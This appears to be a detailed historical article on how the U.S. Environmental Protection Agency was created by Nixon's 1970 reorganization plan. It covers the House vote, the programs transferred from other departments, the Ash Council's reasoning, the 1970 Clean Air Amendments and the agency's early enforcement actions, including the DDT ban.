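A disapproval resolution, H. Res. 1209, reached the House on 15 September. The Committee on Government Operations reported it unfavorably on 23 September, advising the House to vote it down. Holifield described the committee as almost unanimous but conceded that the plan was "a rather small step forward."

The House took up the resolution on 28 September and gave it one hour of debate. Holifield and Erlenborn both had to explain that a "no" vote was a vote for the EPA. Hall asked whether the plan would have taken effect if nobody had brought the resolution to the floor. Erlenborn said it would, and credited Holifield with giving members a chance to vote. Hall then said he would support the plan, though in principle he disapproved of "vetoes in reverse."

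No tally of the vote exists, so it is unknown how many members voted against creating the EPA, or who they were apart from those who had spoken. The Congressional Record prints only "The question was taken," followed by a ruling from the presiding officer, B. F. Sisk of California, that the resolution had failed. There was no roll call, so this was almost certainly a voice vote, in which members call out together and the chair judges which side is larger.

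In his ruling, Sisk said the resolution lacked the votes of a majority of the House's "authorized membership," meaning all of its seats, not just the members voting. It is unclear why he used this test. It came from the 1949 Act, which Congress had since amended, and Holifield did not mention it when he explained the rules that day. The choice of test made no difference to the result because the resolution had so little support.

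No senator introduced a disapproval resolution. The Senate Committee on Government Operations issued a report in favor of the plan on 29 September, though it noted that the law did not require a report. The House declined to reject the plan and the Senate never voted on it, so the Congressional Research Service is only loosely correct when it describes Congress as having approved the plan.

The 146 days between Nixon sending the plan and its taking effect on 2 December included two separate 60-day periods, one for Congress to object and then the delay in section 7. Subtracting the section 7 delay puts the end of the objection period at about 3 October, five days after the House vote. That was 86 days after Nixon sent the plan, so about 26 days had not counted towards the 60 because Congress was in recess. The Federal Register (1970), the government's official journal, printed the plan on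 6 October.

Nixon had not yet announced who would run the new agency when the House voted. The Senate confirmed William Ruckelshaus on 2 December, the day the plan took effect.

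## Which programs were moved, and why they went to a separate agency

Most of the people who joined the EPA in December 1970 kept doing the work they had been doing elsewhere in the government, mainly at Interior, HEW and Agriculture. The Ash Council had chosen most of the programs that moved. It had first leaned toward putting them in an existing department, but decided against it.

Roy Ash ran Litton Industries, a large government contractor, and most of his fellow council members also came from business. He prepared for the congressional hearings with the Ash Council's *Briefing Book for Roy L. Ash* (1970). According to his draft testimony in the book, a full-time staff of seven, helped by consultants, had studied pollution programs in 15 departments and agencies since November 1969 and conducted about 180 interviews.

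### What moved

The table combines the legal functions listed in the Federal Register with estimates for fiscal year 1970 from the Ash Council's April memo.

| Program | Old home | Legal function | Staff | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Water Quality Administration | Interior | Setting and enforcing water standards and helping cities pay for sewage plants, under the Federal Water Pollution Control Act | 2,290 | $258.0 million |
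| National Air Pollution Control Administration | HEW | Approving state air standards and limiting car emissions, under the Clean Air Act | 1,020 | $81.4 million |
| Environmental Control Administration (part) | HEW | Research, model codes and grants on solid waste, water hygiene and radiation | 1,865 | $51.4 million |
| Pesticide program of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) (part) | HEW | Limiting pesticide residues in food, under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | 82 | $3.5 million |
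| Pesticide registration | Agriculture | Registering pesticides, under the 1947 pesticide law | 286 | $4.3 million |
| Environmental radiation standards | Atomic Energy Commission | Limiting radioactive material in the general environment, under the Atomic Energy Act | 20 | $0.5 million |
| Federal Radiation Council | Interagency body | Recommending radiation guidelines to the President | No figure | No figure |
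| Pesticide research, with a laboratory at Gulf Breeze, Florida | Interior | Studying the effects of pesticides on fish and wildlife, under a 1958 law | No figure | No figure |
| Ecological research | Council on Environmental Quality | Studying ecological systems, under the National Environmental Policy Act | No figure | No figure |

The figures for the Environmental Control Administration cover all five of its bureaus, although only two moved entirely and one moved in part. Even with that overcount, the memo's estimates add up to fewer than 5,600 people and about $400 million. Water programs accounted for nearly two-thirds of the money.

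That share soon grew. Chuck Elkins, the budget examiner who worked out the details of the transfers, told the EPA Alumni Association that the agency opened with a budget of $1.4 billion, of which $1.2 billion was for water. Much of the increase was probably for sewage plants, since the 1971 budget request included the construction grants Nixon had announced in February. Grants to cities made up most of the new regulator's budget.

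The *Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Briefing Book* (1970), a confidential set of questions and answers drafted a week before Nixon sent the plan, sets out the council staff's test for which programs to move. The EPA would get only the programs "absolutely necessary" for controlling pollution, and even those would stay where they were if the EPA could get what it needed by agreement.

This test explains several omissions fairly well. Occupational health programs stayed out because they required detailed knowledge of particular industries and inspections of each workplace. HEW kept the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, whose basic research also served doctors and other agencies. The Transportation Department kept its work on cleaner aircraft engines because aircraft produced only 1 or 2 percent of air pollution, and the EPA would have had to take over engine development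 to do the job properly.

The test explains the placement of sewer programs less well. The EPA took Interior's sewage grants, partly because they helped cities meet federal standards. But similar water and sewer programs stayed at Agriculture, Commerce and Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which was one of John Dingell's complaints in the House. The staff thought the case for leaving these programs alone was "at least as strong" as the case for moving them. HUD used its grants to encourage sound planning and economically integrated housing, and an agency within Commerce would probably have ceased to exist if it had lost its grants. These were good reasons to leave the grants where they were, but they had little to do with whether the grants helped control pollution.

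### Radiation: a line at the plant fence

The radiation transfer was the hardest to draft. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed nuclear plants and limited the radioactive material they could release. The Ash Council wanted someone else to set the limits that protected the general public, and its staff described the commission's role as a potentially embarrassing conflict of interest. The commission objected that changing what a plant releases means changing what happens inside it, so limits set by someone else would intrude on the commission's authority.

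Elkins and the commission agreed that the EPA would set limits on the radiation that reached people outside a plant. The commission would keep all its authority inside the plant and would enforce the EPA's limits through its licenses.

They still had to put this into legal language. For most programs the plan could name a statute and transfer the powers under it, but the commission insisted that it had no specific authority to set environmental standards. If that was right, the plan might have been transferring a function that no law had created, which the 1949 Act did not allow. Elkins avoided this problem by identifying the function by the commission office that carried it out. The plan then defined the standards as limits "in the general environment outside the boundaries" of sites where people used radioactive material.

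The main opposition came from the nuclear industry's allies in Congress, especially the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Elkins had to defend the provision at a hearing and later admitted he had not been very convincing. But Congress could not remove the provision without rejecting the whole plan, and he recalled that members did not want to remove anything else.

Several years later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the licensing of nuclear plants, asked the White House to make the EPA give the authority back, arguing that the transfer had been technically flawed. Elkins, by then a senior EPA official, reminded the commission's representatives at the meeting that their side had agreed to the wording, and the EPA kept the authority.

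HEW also had to split its radiation staff, because it was keeping its work on consumer products such as microwave ovens. Elkins remembers the employees standing in a room while the program's head, who was staying, and his deputy, who was leaving, took turns picking them like players for a sandlot baseball team.

### Pesticides: limits on food without the inspectors

Three departments each controlled part of the same decision about pesticides. Agriculture registered a product for sale. The FDA, part of HEW, set the "tolerance," the amount of residue that could legally remain on food. Interior supplied information about fish and wildlife.

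The EPA received both pesticide registration and the power to set tolerances. The council's staff argued that the EPA needed both because, under the existing law, tolerances were the only real check on whether people used a pesticide as its label directed. The Agriculture Department would continue to study how well pesticides killed pests, but would have no formal veto over the EPA's decisions.

The FDA kept the power to remove food with too much pesticide residue from the market, because its inspectors were already checking the same food for other hazards. Agriculture likewise kept its meat and poultry inspections. In its April memo, the Ash Council had suggested that the EPA might delegate enforcement back to the FDA. The final plan allowed delegation only within the EPA, but it left enforcement at the FDA, which had much the same result.

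### The weather agency and the Council on Environmental Quality

The Ash Council's members disagreed about whether to move the Environmental Science Services Administration (ESSA), which included the Weather Bureau, into the EPA. ESSA had 9,056 employees, more than all the pollution programs combined. Some members wanted its monitoring stations as the core of the EPA's own network, while others thought the EPA could get the data by agreement, as other agencies did. They all agreed that the decision was mainly political. Adding most of ESSA would have more than doubled the new agency, to about 13,000 people, and the question was whether the EPA needed to be that large to be noticed.

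Nixon kept ESSA in the Commerce Department as the largest part of NOAA, which he proposed in a separate plan on the same day. In *Special Message to the Congress About Reorganization Plans*, Nixon (1970) explained that ESSA would supply 70 percent of NOAA's staff, so building the agency around it in Commerce involved "the least dislocation." The EPA lost no regulatory power as a result, because none of the programs that went to NOAA had legal authority over pollution.

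Nixon rejected the Ash Council's proposal that the EPA absorb the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which was not yet four months old when Ash sent his memo. In the memo, the Ash Council argued that the law creating CEQ already described almost everything the EPA should do, and that the only major addition needed was the power to set and enforce standards. Nixon compared CEQ to the Council of Economic Advisers and wanted it to advise on all environmental policy, including parks, wildlife and population growth, while the EPA ran the pollution programs. He transferred only CEQ's authority to study ecological systems to the EPA.

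By July the Ash Council's staff had to defend this decision to Congress. Their prepared answer, in the *Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Briefing Book*, was that a merger would make CEQ much less useful, because its influence depended on its small size and its place in the President's own office. The council had not mentioned this problem in April, when it recommended the merger.

### The argument for a separate agency

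The council's case had three premises:

1. Pollutants move between air, water and land, so one organization should deal with all of them.
2. A department with another mission will not judge pollution impartially, or other departments will not believe that it does.
3. An agency that sets standards needs its own research, monitoring and enforcement.

In his draft testimony, Ash showed how pollution can move from air to water with the example of a factory that faced legal action over the smoke from its stacks. The factory installed wet scrubbers, which wash pollutants out of smoke, and its emissions fell to an acceptable level. But the scrubbers produced a sludge, which the factory routinely emptied into a nearby river. Several years after the original case, the factory faced legal action again for polluting the river.

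This is a strong reason to consider air and water together, but an enlarged HEW or Interior could have done that too. The council's staff doubted that better cooperation between the existing departments would be enough, because the departments had already tried it. Agriculture, HEW and Interior were registering pesticides under an interagency agreement that the staff called cumbersome. When the water program moved to Interior in 1966, HEW kept a bureau for the health aspects of water, and that split had not worked well either.

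The premise about impartiality was the stronger reason for making the EPA a separate agency. The Agriculture Department promoted farm production and also decided which pesticides farmers could buy. The Interior Department was responsible for mining, oil drilling and irrigation projects that caused pollution. The staff concluded that an agency that sets pollution standards should not belong to a department that also makes decisions about developing a particular industry or resource.

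The council applied the same reasoning to HEW. Although HEW promoted no polluting industry, the council thought a health department might put health ahead of transportation or housing. It therefore objected to any department with a strong mission of its own, of which those with a conflict of interest were the clearest case.

Nixon said that other departments might question a department's objectivity "whether fairly or unfairly." This is easier to defend than a claim of actual bias, because even a scrupulous department could have trouble persuading the others that it was neutral. It also needs less evidence, and the Ash Council's memo gives no example of a standard that a department had weakened to help an industry.

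The staff expected Congress to ask whether an agency concerned only with pollution would have a bias of its own. Ash's draft answer was that the EPA would have to set reasonable standards, because unreasonable ones would damage its credibility with everyone it had to work with, and "the alternative is to be ignored." The staff added that the air and water laws already required hearings on proposed standards, and that the EPA would have economists to assess what its standards cost. The hearings were a legal safeguard, but the rest was a prediction about how the agency would behave.

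A more awkward objection was that a separate agency conflicted with Ash's own ideas about management. He normally wanted one official to oversee competing interests and settle disputes before they reached the President. That would have put the office that limited water pollution in the same department as the offices that dug mines and built dams. The council answered that nearly every department affected the environment, so no single department could cover all the competing interests. A Secretary of the Interior could weigh oil drilling against clean water, but would still have to argue with other secretaries about highways, farms and cities.

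The premise about research, monitoring and enforcement determined how large the agency would be. In its memo, the Ash Council argued that officials who set standards need research to know that a standard is sound, monitoring to know whether it is working, money to help people comply, and legal powers to use against those who don't. The staff worried that without its own scientists the EPA would depend on other agencies' priorities and budgets, and on information that reflected those agencies' interests.

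Some people involved thought the EPA could manage without any laboratories, according to Elkins. The council decided to give it applied research, which supports particular standards, and leave most basic research elsewhere.

The final plan did not follow the third premise consistently. The Atomic Energy Commission would enforce the EPA's radiation standards, the FDA would enforce the EPA's limits on food, and ESSA and the Geological Survey would do much of the EPA's monitoring. The council was willing to separate standards from enforcement where another agency already had the inspectors or issued the licenses.

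### The alternatives the council rejected

The idea of a **department of natural resources and environment** had the longest history. *環境をめぐる権限の分散と統合* (Oikawa 2015), a Japanese study of how the United States divided and combined authority over the environment, traces it to the 1930s. Franklin Roosevelt's administration proposed a Department of Conservation in that decade, but the Forest Service and its allies defeated it. In 1967 Senator Frank Moss of Utah introduced a bill to turn Interior into a Department of Natural Resources and to move the Forest Service from Agriculture and the air program from HEW into it.

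The best argument for such a department was that air and water are natural resources too. One secretary could plan for land, energy and water together and settle many conflicts between development and protection without involving the President. Interior already had the largest pollution program.

Senator Edmund Muskie gave the main argument against giving air pollution control to the Interior Department in his statement on the Moss bill. He thought it unreasonable for a department that regulated mining and oil development to regulate the resulting air pollution. He suggested that "an independent agency" might become necessary for such problems. This was more than two years before the Ash Council recommended one. The council made the same objection about bias, and its staff added that many pollution problems were urban, whereas Interior was largely "a Western and rural Department."

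A new Cabinet department also faced a practical obstacle in Congress. Douglas Costle, who worked on the environmental proposals for the Ash Council and later ran the EPA, was convinced that interest groups would tear the bill to pieces there. He described this in the EPA's oral history interview *Douglas M. Costle* (2001).

One option was to move the other programs into a new administration inside HEW, which already had the air program and medical researchers. Protecting people's health was the most important reason for limiting pollution, and this option would have kept the scientists who studied the effects of pollution close to the officials who set the limits. But the council thought it would give too little weight to ecology and recreation. HEW was also already the second-largest department, after Defense, so a pollution office would have had to compete for money and for its managers'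 attention.

One option was to create a small office near the President that would set or approve standards while the departments kept their programs. This would have caused the least disruption, and it might have avoided the year or two of delay that Dingell later predicted for the EPA. The council objected that an office without its own staff or money would be "yet another coordinating entity of sorts." Ash also briefly considered a coordinating council, but Costle recalled the Washington rule that "everybody wants to coordinate, but nobody wants to be coordinated."

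Costle said the council never seriously considered a multi-member commission like the Federal Trade Commission. The council's members associated commissions with the economic regulation of industry and thought such bodies belonged as much to Congress as to the President.

### Lobbying inside the government

The Ash Council did not at first favor a separate agency. In November 1969 a White House task force had proposed a combined department for the environment and natural resources, and Ash liked the idea, though Costle's staff group did not. According to Oikawa, who draws on a 1980 study by Alfred Marcus, the group's proposal for an independent pollution agency reached Ash on 15 March 1970. Ash rejected it on 8 April because he believed competing interests should be united, but three weeks later he recommended it to Nixon.

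Meanwhile, Costle and his colleagues had briefed the Cabinet members whose programs might move. Each one argued for putting the new organization in his own department. Even the Army asked for it, saying its Corps of Engineers needed a new mission. Russell Train, the chairman of CEQ, was the first to argue for an independent agency. He thought the public would consider anything less inadequate.

HEW's papers give the clearest view of one department's tactics. Its *Discussion Outline for Use with Roy Ash, Russell Train & John Whitaker*, a draft for a meeting with Ash, Train and a White House aide in the spring of 1970, says the department had no "expansionist" ambitions and would accept either an independent agency or a larger role for itself. In private notes for another meeting, HEW admitted that its "first choice was to obtain all environmental pieces" and called the EPA a "strong second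 choice" compared with a transformed Interior.

HEW had a stake in the outcome, but its arguments were reasonable. Its officials pointed out that resource programs had much larger budgets, so pollution control would usually lose disputes inside a combined department, and the public would never hear about them. They asked why pollution control shouldn't go to Commerce if the aim was to settle conflicts within one department. They also warned that Nixon would look bad beside Muskie, who was proposing an independent agency.

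Maurice Stans, the Secretary of Commerce, opposed the combined department too, but wanted the programs to stay where they were, with closer coordination. His department was about to take charge of an advisory council with two representatives from each major polluting industry. Frederic Malek, HEW's deputy under secretary, met Stans on 31 March and told him that coordination between departments had rarely worked. Malek later reported that he had softened Stans's position "somewhat."

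Malek also noted that George Romney of HUD and John Volpe of Transportation had endorsed "the Ash Council proposal." At that date he probably meant the combined department, since he had just described it as the council's proposal and was planning to follow up with both men.

Accounts differ on why Ash changed his mind. Costle remembered him reasoning that pollution standards needed to reflect every department's perspective, so an agency outside all of them should set the standards. John Quarles, then at Interior, thought Ash never liked the idea but accepted it as better than the existing arrangement. Some scholars give much of the credit to HEW's decision to support an independent agency. Oikawa doubts that this is enough of an explanation, and suggests that the environment was a new enough idea that no department yet owned it, so merging programs in its name provoked less rivalry than merging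 them in the name of conservation.

HEW's papers fit that explanation fairly well, although they show only one department's side. HEW wanted the programs itself, but it cared more about keeping them from Interior, so a separate agency was an acceptable second choice. By June, Malek was telling HEW's incoming secretary that the department had supported the new agency "from the beginning," which is hard to reconcile with the private notes.

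HEW also tried to influence the EPA's design. It wanted an informal promise that it could help build the agency's health expertise and recruit its key people. It was particularly worried about some 650 Public Health Service officers, whose personnel system let them retire after 20 years. Budget officials did not want that system at the EPA. Elkins argued that many of these officers were running the air and drinking water programs and that losing them would be disastrous, and he eventually won.

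The question of CEQ came up again in the fall, and by early October the White House had tentatively decided that one person should head both CEQ and the EPA. Train was the leading candidate. Malek objected in a confidential memo to H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, arguing that the same person would be both prosecutor and judge when the EPA clashed with other departments. He also wanted a full-time manager who could show results by the end of 1971, in time for the 1972 election, and he did not think Train was a strong manager. Nixon chose Ruckelshaus for the EPA instead.

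### Nixon's exception to his own rule

Nixon had told Congress in July that creating the EPA was an exception to his principle that "additional new independent agencies normally should not be created." The Ash Council also generally tried to reduce the number of agencies reporting to the President. Nixon made the exception because he found the arguments against using an existing department "compelling."

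Nixon still held to the principle. In his 1971 State of the Union address, he proposed merging the departments that ran most social and economic programs into four larger ones. On 6 February 1971 he released two of the Ash Council's memos to support his plans, according to the Nixon Foundation's *43 Years Ago Today* (2014). One concerned a Department of Natural Resources, which the council had been planning all along. In its April memo on pollution, the council had told Nixon to expect a second memo on natural resources.

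## What the EPA could do without a founding statute

William Ruckelshaus took office on 4 December 1970 with the same powers over pollution that several other officials had held a week earlier, because the plan only transferred existing powers. Some of the EPA's early successes came from using these powers more forcefully, and others came from laws that Congress passed later. The two are easiest to tell apart for air pollution, because Congress rewrote the air law on 31 December, 29 days after the plan took effect.

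### Air pollution in the EPA's first month

Ruckelshaus inherited the *Air Quality Act of 1967*. It made pollution control "the primary responsibility of States and local governments" and gave the Secretary of HEW mostly supporting duties, which now passed to the EPA's Administrator. He could fund research, give grants to state agencies and mark out regions that shared the same air. He could also publish "criteria," scientific summaries of the harm each pollutant did at different concentrations.

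The criteria started a slow process in the states. A governor who received them had 90 days to promise that the state would set air quality standards. The state then had 180 days to adopt the standards and another 180 to adopt a plan for enforcing them. If the state did nothing, the Administrator could propose standards himself, but he had to hold a conference first and then give the state another six months to adopt its own. A governor who still objected could demand a hearing before a board of at least five people, most of them from outside the Administrator's organization. If the board wanted changes to the standards, the Administrator had to make them.

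His powers against an individual polluter were weaker still. If smoke from a factory in one state was harming people in another, the Administrator could take these steps:

1. He called a conference of the pollution agencies concerned, with at least 30 days' notice.
2. If he thought they were making too little progress, he recommended a remedy and waited at least six months.
3. If nobody acted, he called a public hearing before another board, with three weeks' notice.
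4. If the board agreed that the pollution was continuing, he sent its recommendations to the factory and allowed at least six more months.
5. If the factory still did nothing, he could ask the Attorney General to sue.

This process took well over a year, and the court then had to consider whether a remedy was practical and affordable. If the smoke stayed within one state, the Administrator needed the governor's request before seeking a lawsuit. He could never fine the factory for its smoke or order it to stop. The Act let him require a company to report its emissions in connection with a conference, and a company that failed to report owed $100 a day.

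His one faster option was to ask the Attorney General to seek an immediate injunction, which he could do if pollution posed an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health and local authorities had not acted. A summary of the bill in the Congressional Record gave the example of Thanksgiving 1966, when a temperature inversion trapped pollution over New York City.

The Administrator had much more power over car makers. He could set emission limits for new vehicles and test whether they complied, and sellers risked a fine of up to $1,000 for each vehicle that did not comply. He could also make companies register fuel additives. But the Act's only permit system for air pollution covered the federal government's own buildings and installations.

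The 1967 Act had accomplished little by the time the EPA inherited it. Rogers (1990), who chaired the House subcommittee that handled the 1970 amendments, calls the Act's regional approach "a notable failure" in *The Clean Air Act of 1970*. HEW had designated fewer than three dozen of the more than 100 air quality regions Congress expected, and no state had developed a full control program. Moving HEW's powers to a new agency did not shorten any of the Act's waiting periods.

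### What Congress added on 31 December

The *Clean Air Amendments of 1970* replaced most of this procedure. The table compares the main powers before and after.

| Subject | 1967 Act | 1970 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality standards | States set them, and the Administrator could step in only after long delays | The Administrator sets national standards, with the first proposals due within 30 days and final versions within 90 days after that |
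| Deadline for clean air | "A reasonable time" | Three years after approval of a state's plan for the standards that protect health, with a possible two-year extension |
| State without an adequate plan | No federal power to write one | The Administrator writes the plan |
| New factories | No federal emission limits | National limits for each category of factory |
| Especially hazardous pollutants | No separate limits | National limits for new and existing sources |
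| Factory that breaks the rules | Conference, hearing and a possible lawsuit | An order from the Administrator, with up to $25,000 a day and a year in prison for knowingly violating it |
| Inspections | Written reports in connection with a conference | A right to enter, copy records and sample emissions |
| New cars | Limits that took account of feasibility and cost, with fines of up to $1,000 per vehicle | Cuts of 90 percent, with penalties of up to $10,000 per vehicle |

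Congress itself set the emissions targets for cars. By the 1975 model year, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons had to fall 90 percent below the 1970 limits, and by the 1976 model year, nitrogen oxides had to fall 90 percent below the levels measured in 1971 cars. The Administrator could postpone either deadline for a year, but only after a public hearing and if the technology was not available.

The amendments also gave the EPA work that no department had been doing. The Administrator had to comment publicly on other agencies' bills, regulations and major projects when they affected matters within his authority. If he found a proposal unsatisfactory, he had to refer it to the Council on Environmental Quality. Congress created a noise office inside the EPA and authorized up to $30 million for it. Nixon had said in July that the EPA would develop expertise on noise, but his plan could not give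 it new legal authority to act on it.

Some provisions only settled details left over from the merger. One replaced "Secretary" with "Administrator" throughout the air law, so that it named the EPA's head directly. Another let the Public Health Service officers HEW had worried about move into ordinary civil service jobs at the EPA within two years, with credit toward their pensions.

### Congress was already working on the air law

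The House had passed its version of the amendments in June, about a month before Nixon sent his reorganization plan, by a vote of 374 to 1 according to the Natural Resources Council of Maine. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate passed the bill 73 to 0 on 22 September, six days before the House voted on the plan. If the House had rejected the plan, the new powers would presumably have gone to the Secretary of HEW.

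Nixon's administration helped write the Clean Air Act. Daniels, Follett and Davis write in *The Making of the Clean Air Act* that the idea of national standards came from the White House, and that Muskie then pushed through a more comprehensive bill. Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turns Fifty* (2020) recounts that Nixon considered vetoing the final version because of Muskie's requirements for car makers, but his aides persuaded him to sign it and seek changes later. It is therefore hard to argue that the EPA's creation made Congress willing to give it these powers.

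The merger did give the EPA a head start in using them. In *William D. Ruckelshaus* (1993), an EPA oral history interview, the former Administrator recalled that HEW had already prepared a six-foot pile of scientific documents behind the first national standards. His staff gave him the standards three or four days before the deadline and told him everyone had agreed to them. He announced the standards after making a few changes. Industry leaders then complained to the White House, which set up a committee to review the EPA's rules. The same scientists could have done this work at HEW, so the standards are weak evidence for the value of a separate agency.

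The later results also owe more to the new law than to the merger. *The Guardian*, an official history of the EPA's first years (Williams, 1993), reports that by 1973 the agency and the car makers had agreed to use catalytic converters, which would cut emissions from 1975 cars by 85 percent. In 1974 EPA officials estimated that industry was releasing 25 percent less sulfur dioxide than in 1970, and 14 percent less dust, smoke and soot. But Congress extended the deadlines, and Rogers concedes that most of the national standards went unmet.

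Politics also limited how far the EPA could use its new powers. Its plan for Los Angeles included a charge on more than 90,000 downtown parking spaces, which would have reached $450 a year per space by 1976. Businesses, labor leaders and local officials objected, and members of Congress supported a measure to suspend the rules. The EPA backed down, even though it had the strongest air law Congress had ever passed.

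### Using the old water laws

The EPA relied on older laws in its first actions against water polluters. Before the merger, Interior's water office had mostly used publicity against them. Ruckelshaus remembered that Murray Stein, an Interior official, was famous for holding hearings around the country and ridiculing local polluters. This sometimes shamed them into acting.

Ruckelshaus wanted to show quickly that the EPA would confront large institutions. A week after taking office, he told a meeting of city officials that the agency was giving Atlanta, Detroit and Cleveland formal notice that they had 180 days to stop violating water quality standards. Carl Stokes, the mayor of Cleveland, accused him of singling out cities run by Democrats.

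The EPA used an 1899 law on rivers and harbors against industrial polluters. In its first year it referred 152 pollution cases to the Justice Department, most of them about water. It could not take polluters to court on its own authority, so it depended on the department's lawyers.

Williams describes one of the first large cases, against Armco Steel. In September 1971 a federal judge found that the company was putting more than half a ton of toxic chemicals, mostly cyanides and phenols, into the Houston Ship Channel every day, along with three to six tons of ammonia. The judge ordered Armco to stop all discharges. Armco's president complained to Nixon, and the company warned that 300 workers would lose their jobs. A White House aide pressed the EPA to propose a 60-day delay so the two sides could negotiate.

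The EPA's enforcement chief, John Quarles, telephoned the regional staff while another White House aide listened. The staff said Armco had been planning the layoffs before the EPA acted. The EPA kept up its case even though Armco had friends in the White House, but it needed a newspaper's help to get the result it wanted. Armco agreed to install proven treatment technology only after the *Washington Star* reported that the company had contributed significantly to Nixon's campaign.

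A willing administrator could clearly do more with the old water laws than Interior had been doing. It is less certain that having a separate agency made this possible. Public opinion had also changed, and Ruckelshaus told his interviewer that without public support for environmental protection, "it won't happen." When he prosecuted polluters for the state of Indiana in the early 1960s, he had very little public support, and companies regularly threatened to move south.

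### DDT

The DDT case is better evidence that moving a power can change how officials use it. Farmers, foresters and health officials had sprayed the insecticide since the 1940s. It stays in the environment for years, and Carson's *Silent Spring* had described how it builds up in the food chain. Several states had banned it by 1968. But the Agriculture Department's pesticide staff included many of the entomologists who had designed the registration system, and they tended to stress a pesticide's effectiveness and play down uncertain health risks. Agriculture Secretary Clifford Hardin maintained that DDT was not an "imminent hazard."

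The pesticide law offered two ways to take a product off the market. The official in charge could suspend its registration immediately if it posed an imminent hazard, or begin cancelling the registration, which could leave the product on sale during a long review. The Environmental Defense Fund sued to make the Agriculture Department act on DDT. The EPA then took over the department's power to suspend and cancel registrations, along with the lawsuit. In January 1971 a federal appeals court ordered Ruckelshaus to begin cancellation and to consider an immediate suspension.

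After a 60-day review, Ruckelshaus declined to suspend DDT. Environmentalists were furious, and some suspected the influence of Jamie Whitten, a Mississippi congressman who oversaw the EPA's appropriations and had written a book against pesticide regulation. Williams offers the simpler explanation that Ruckelshaus had inherited Agriculture's pesticide staff in the reorganization, and that they gave him the same advice they had given Hardin.

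The longer process reached a different result. The EPA held months of hearings, and two expert groups, the Hilton and Mrak commissions, recommended phasing DDT out because it was persistent and studies suggested that it might cause cancer in people. But the hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, recommended in April 1972 that its remaining essential uses continue. Ruckelshaus overruled him in June and banned nearly all of them.

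The merger was probably not necessary for the hearings, because the appeals court could have ordered a Secretary of Agriculture to begin the same process. It mattered more for the final decision, which the law left to one official. Ruckelshaus's own examiner had given him a respectable reason to keep DDT on the market, and a Secretary responsible for farm production would have been much more likely to accept it. The DDT case therefore supports the Ash Council's argument about departments with conflicting missions. Ruckelshaus needed no new power to ban DDT, and he did so before Congress strengthened the pesticide law in October 1972.

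But DDT was an unusually favorable case, because the Department of Agriculture already had the legal power to take a pesticide off the market and had been reluctant to use it. The Administrator could not have taken similar action against an ordinary factory under the 1967 air law, no matter how determined he was.

### The laws that followed

Over the next two decades Congress gave the EPA most of the powers that people now associate with it.

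| Year | Law | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Clean Water Act | Enforceable limits on discharges into U.S. waters |
| 1972 | Marine Protection, Research, and Sanctuaries Act | Permits for dumping waste at sea |
| 1974 | Safe Drinking Water Act | National drinking water standards |
| 1976 | Toxic Substances Control Act | Regulation of commercial chemicals |
| 1976 | Resource Conservation and Recovery Act | Rules for handling and disposing of hazardous waste |
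| 1980 | Superfund law | Cleanup of contaminated sites |
| 1986 | Emergency Planning and Community Right to Know Act | Public reporting of toxic releases |

The law on solid waste changed as much as the law on air did. The bureau that the EPA inherited from HEW could not tell a chemical company how to dispose of its waste, and the EPA lacked that authority for its first six years, until a new law granted it.

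Ruckelshaus thought Congress had learned too simple a lesson from the car standards. He agreed that the 90 percent target had largely worked, even though nobody knew in 1970 how to meet it. But a few large companies made nearly all American cars and controlled their own research, and Japanese competitors had testified that they could meet the deadline. He thought it often made no sense when Congress then applied similar standards and deadlines to many other kinds of pollution, including pollution from far more numerous and scattered sources, such as sewage plants and farms.

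He also complained that Congress kept adding duties without funding them. He dealt with this by warning the committees that he would miss their deadlines, then reminding them of the warning when he did.

### Offices by type of pollution

The Ash Council had pointed out that pollutants move between air, water and land. This suggested that the EPA should organize its offices by task, with one setting standards for every kind of pollution, another doing research and another enforcing the rules. Alain Enthoven, who had analyzed organizations for the Defense Department, recommended this kind of structure.

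Douglas Costle, by then a consultant to the new agency, saw the merits of Enthoven's idea but advised moving gradually. The laws the EPA administered dealt with air, water and pesticides separately, and Ruckelshaus wanted results quickly. He settled on three stages:

- In December 1970 the EPA created three assistant administrators by task: one for planning and management, one for standards, enforcement and legal work, and one for research and monitoring. It also kept five program offices, for water, air, pesticides, radiation and solid waste.
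- In April 1971 it grouped the five programs under two more assistant administrators, one for air and water and one for the rest.
- In the last stage it was to abolish the program offices altogether.

The last stage never happened. Williams explains that Ruckelshaus and his successors had no time and little desire for another upheaval while they were fighting polluters. As a result, he concludes, the EPA kept reopening an "unsolvable" argument about its structure. In 2026 the agency still had separate offices for air and radiation, water, land and chemicals, according to the Congressional Research Service, although a single office handled most enforcement.

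The program offices survived partly because the separate laws they administered stayed in force. An air official administered an air statute with its own budget and deadlines and would have had to answer for missing those deadlines, but no law set a deadline for considering air and water together.

Congress also kept its committees separate, as Chet Holifield had promised the House in 1970, so Ruckelshaus reported to 15 of them. When he asked the chairmen to consolidate them, each agreed on the condition that his own committee be in charge. By the early 1990s, he put the number of committees at about 50. Different committees wrote the different pollution laws, so keeping the committees separate also made a unified law less likely.

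The EPA did integrate some programs. It replaced separate, overlapping regions for air, water and solid waste with ten regional offices that each handled every program. The merger also brought rival pesticide staffs under one Administrator. Ruckelshaus said that Agriculture's pesticide office had been created to stop what HEW was doing to regulate pesticides. After the merger, the Administrator could settle disagreements between the staffs, as he did in the DDT dispute.

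### What an organic statute might have changed

No statute gives the EPA a general duty to protect the environment, so the tests it must apply differ from one pollution law to the next. The EPA's regulations describe its purpose as coordinated action against pollution "on a systematic basis," but the agency can rewrite those regulations.

The differences are large even within the 1970 amendments. The main air quality standards had to protect health with "an adequate margin of safety," and the amendments did not tell the Administrator to consider cost. He had to consider cost when setting standards for new factories, and to provide "an ample margin of safety" when setting them for hazardous pollutants. For cars, Congress itself chose the percentage by which emissions had to fall.

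This matters most when solving one problem creates another, as the scrubbers did in Roy Ash's factory example. The EPA could regulate both the smoke and the sludge, which was an improvement on having two departments do it. But the air law specified how clean the air should be, the water law dealt with the river, and no general law gave the Administrator a rule for finding the least harmful combination of smoke and sludge. An organic statute could have included one, if Congress had been able to agree on it.

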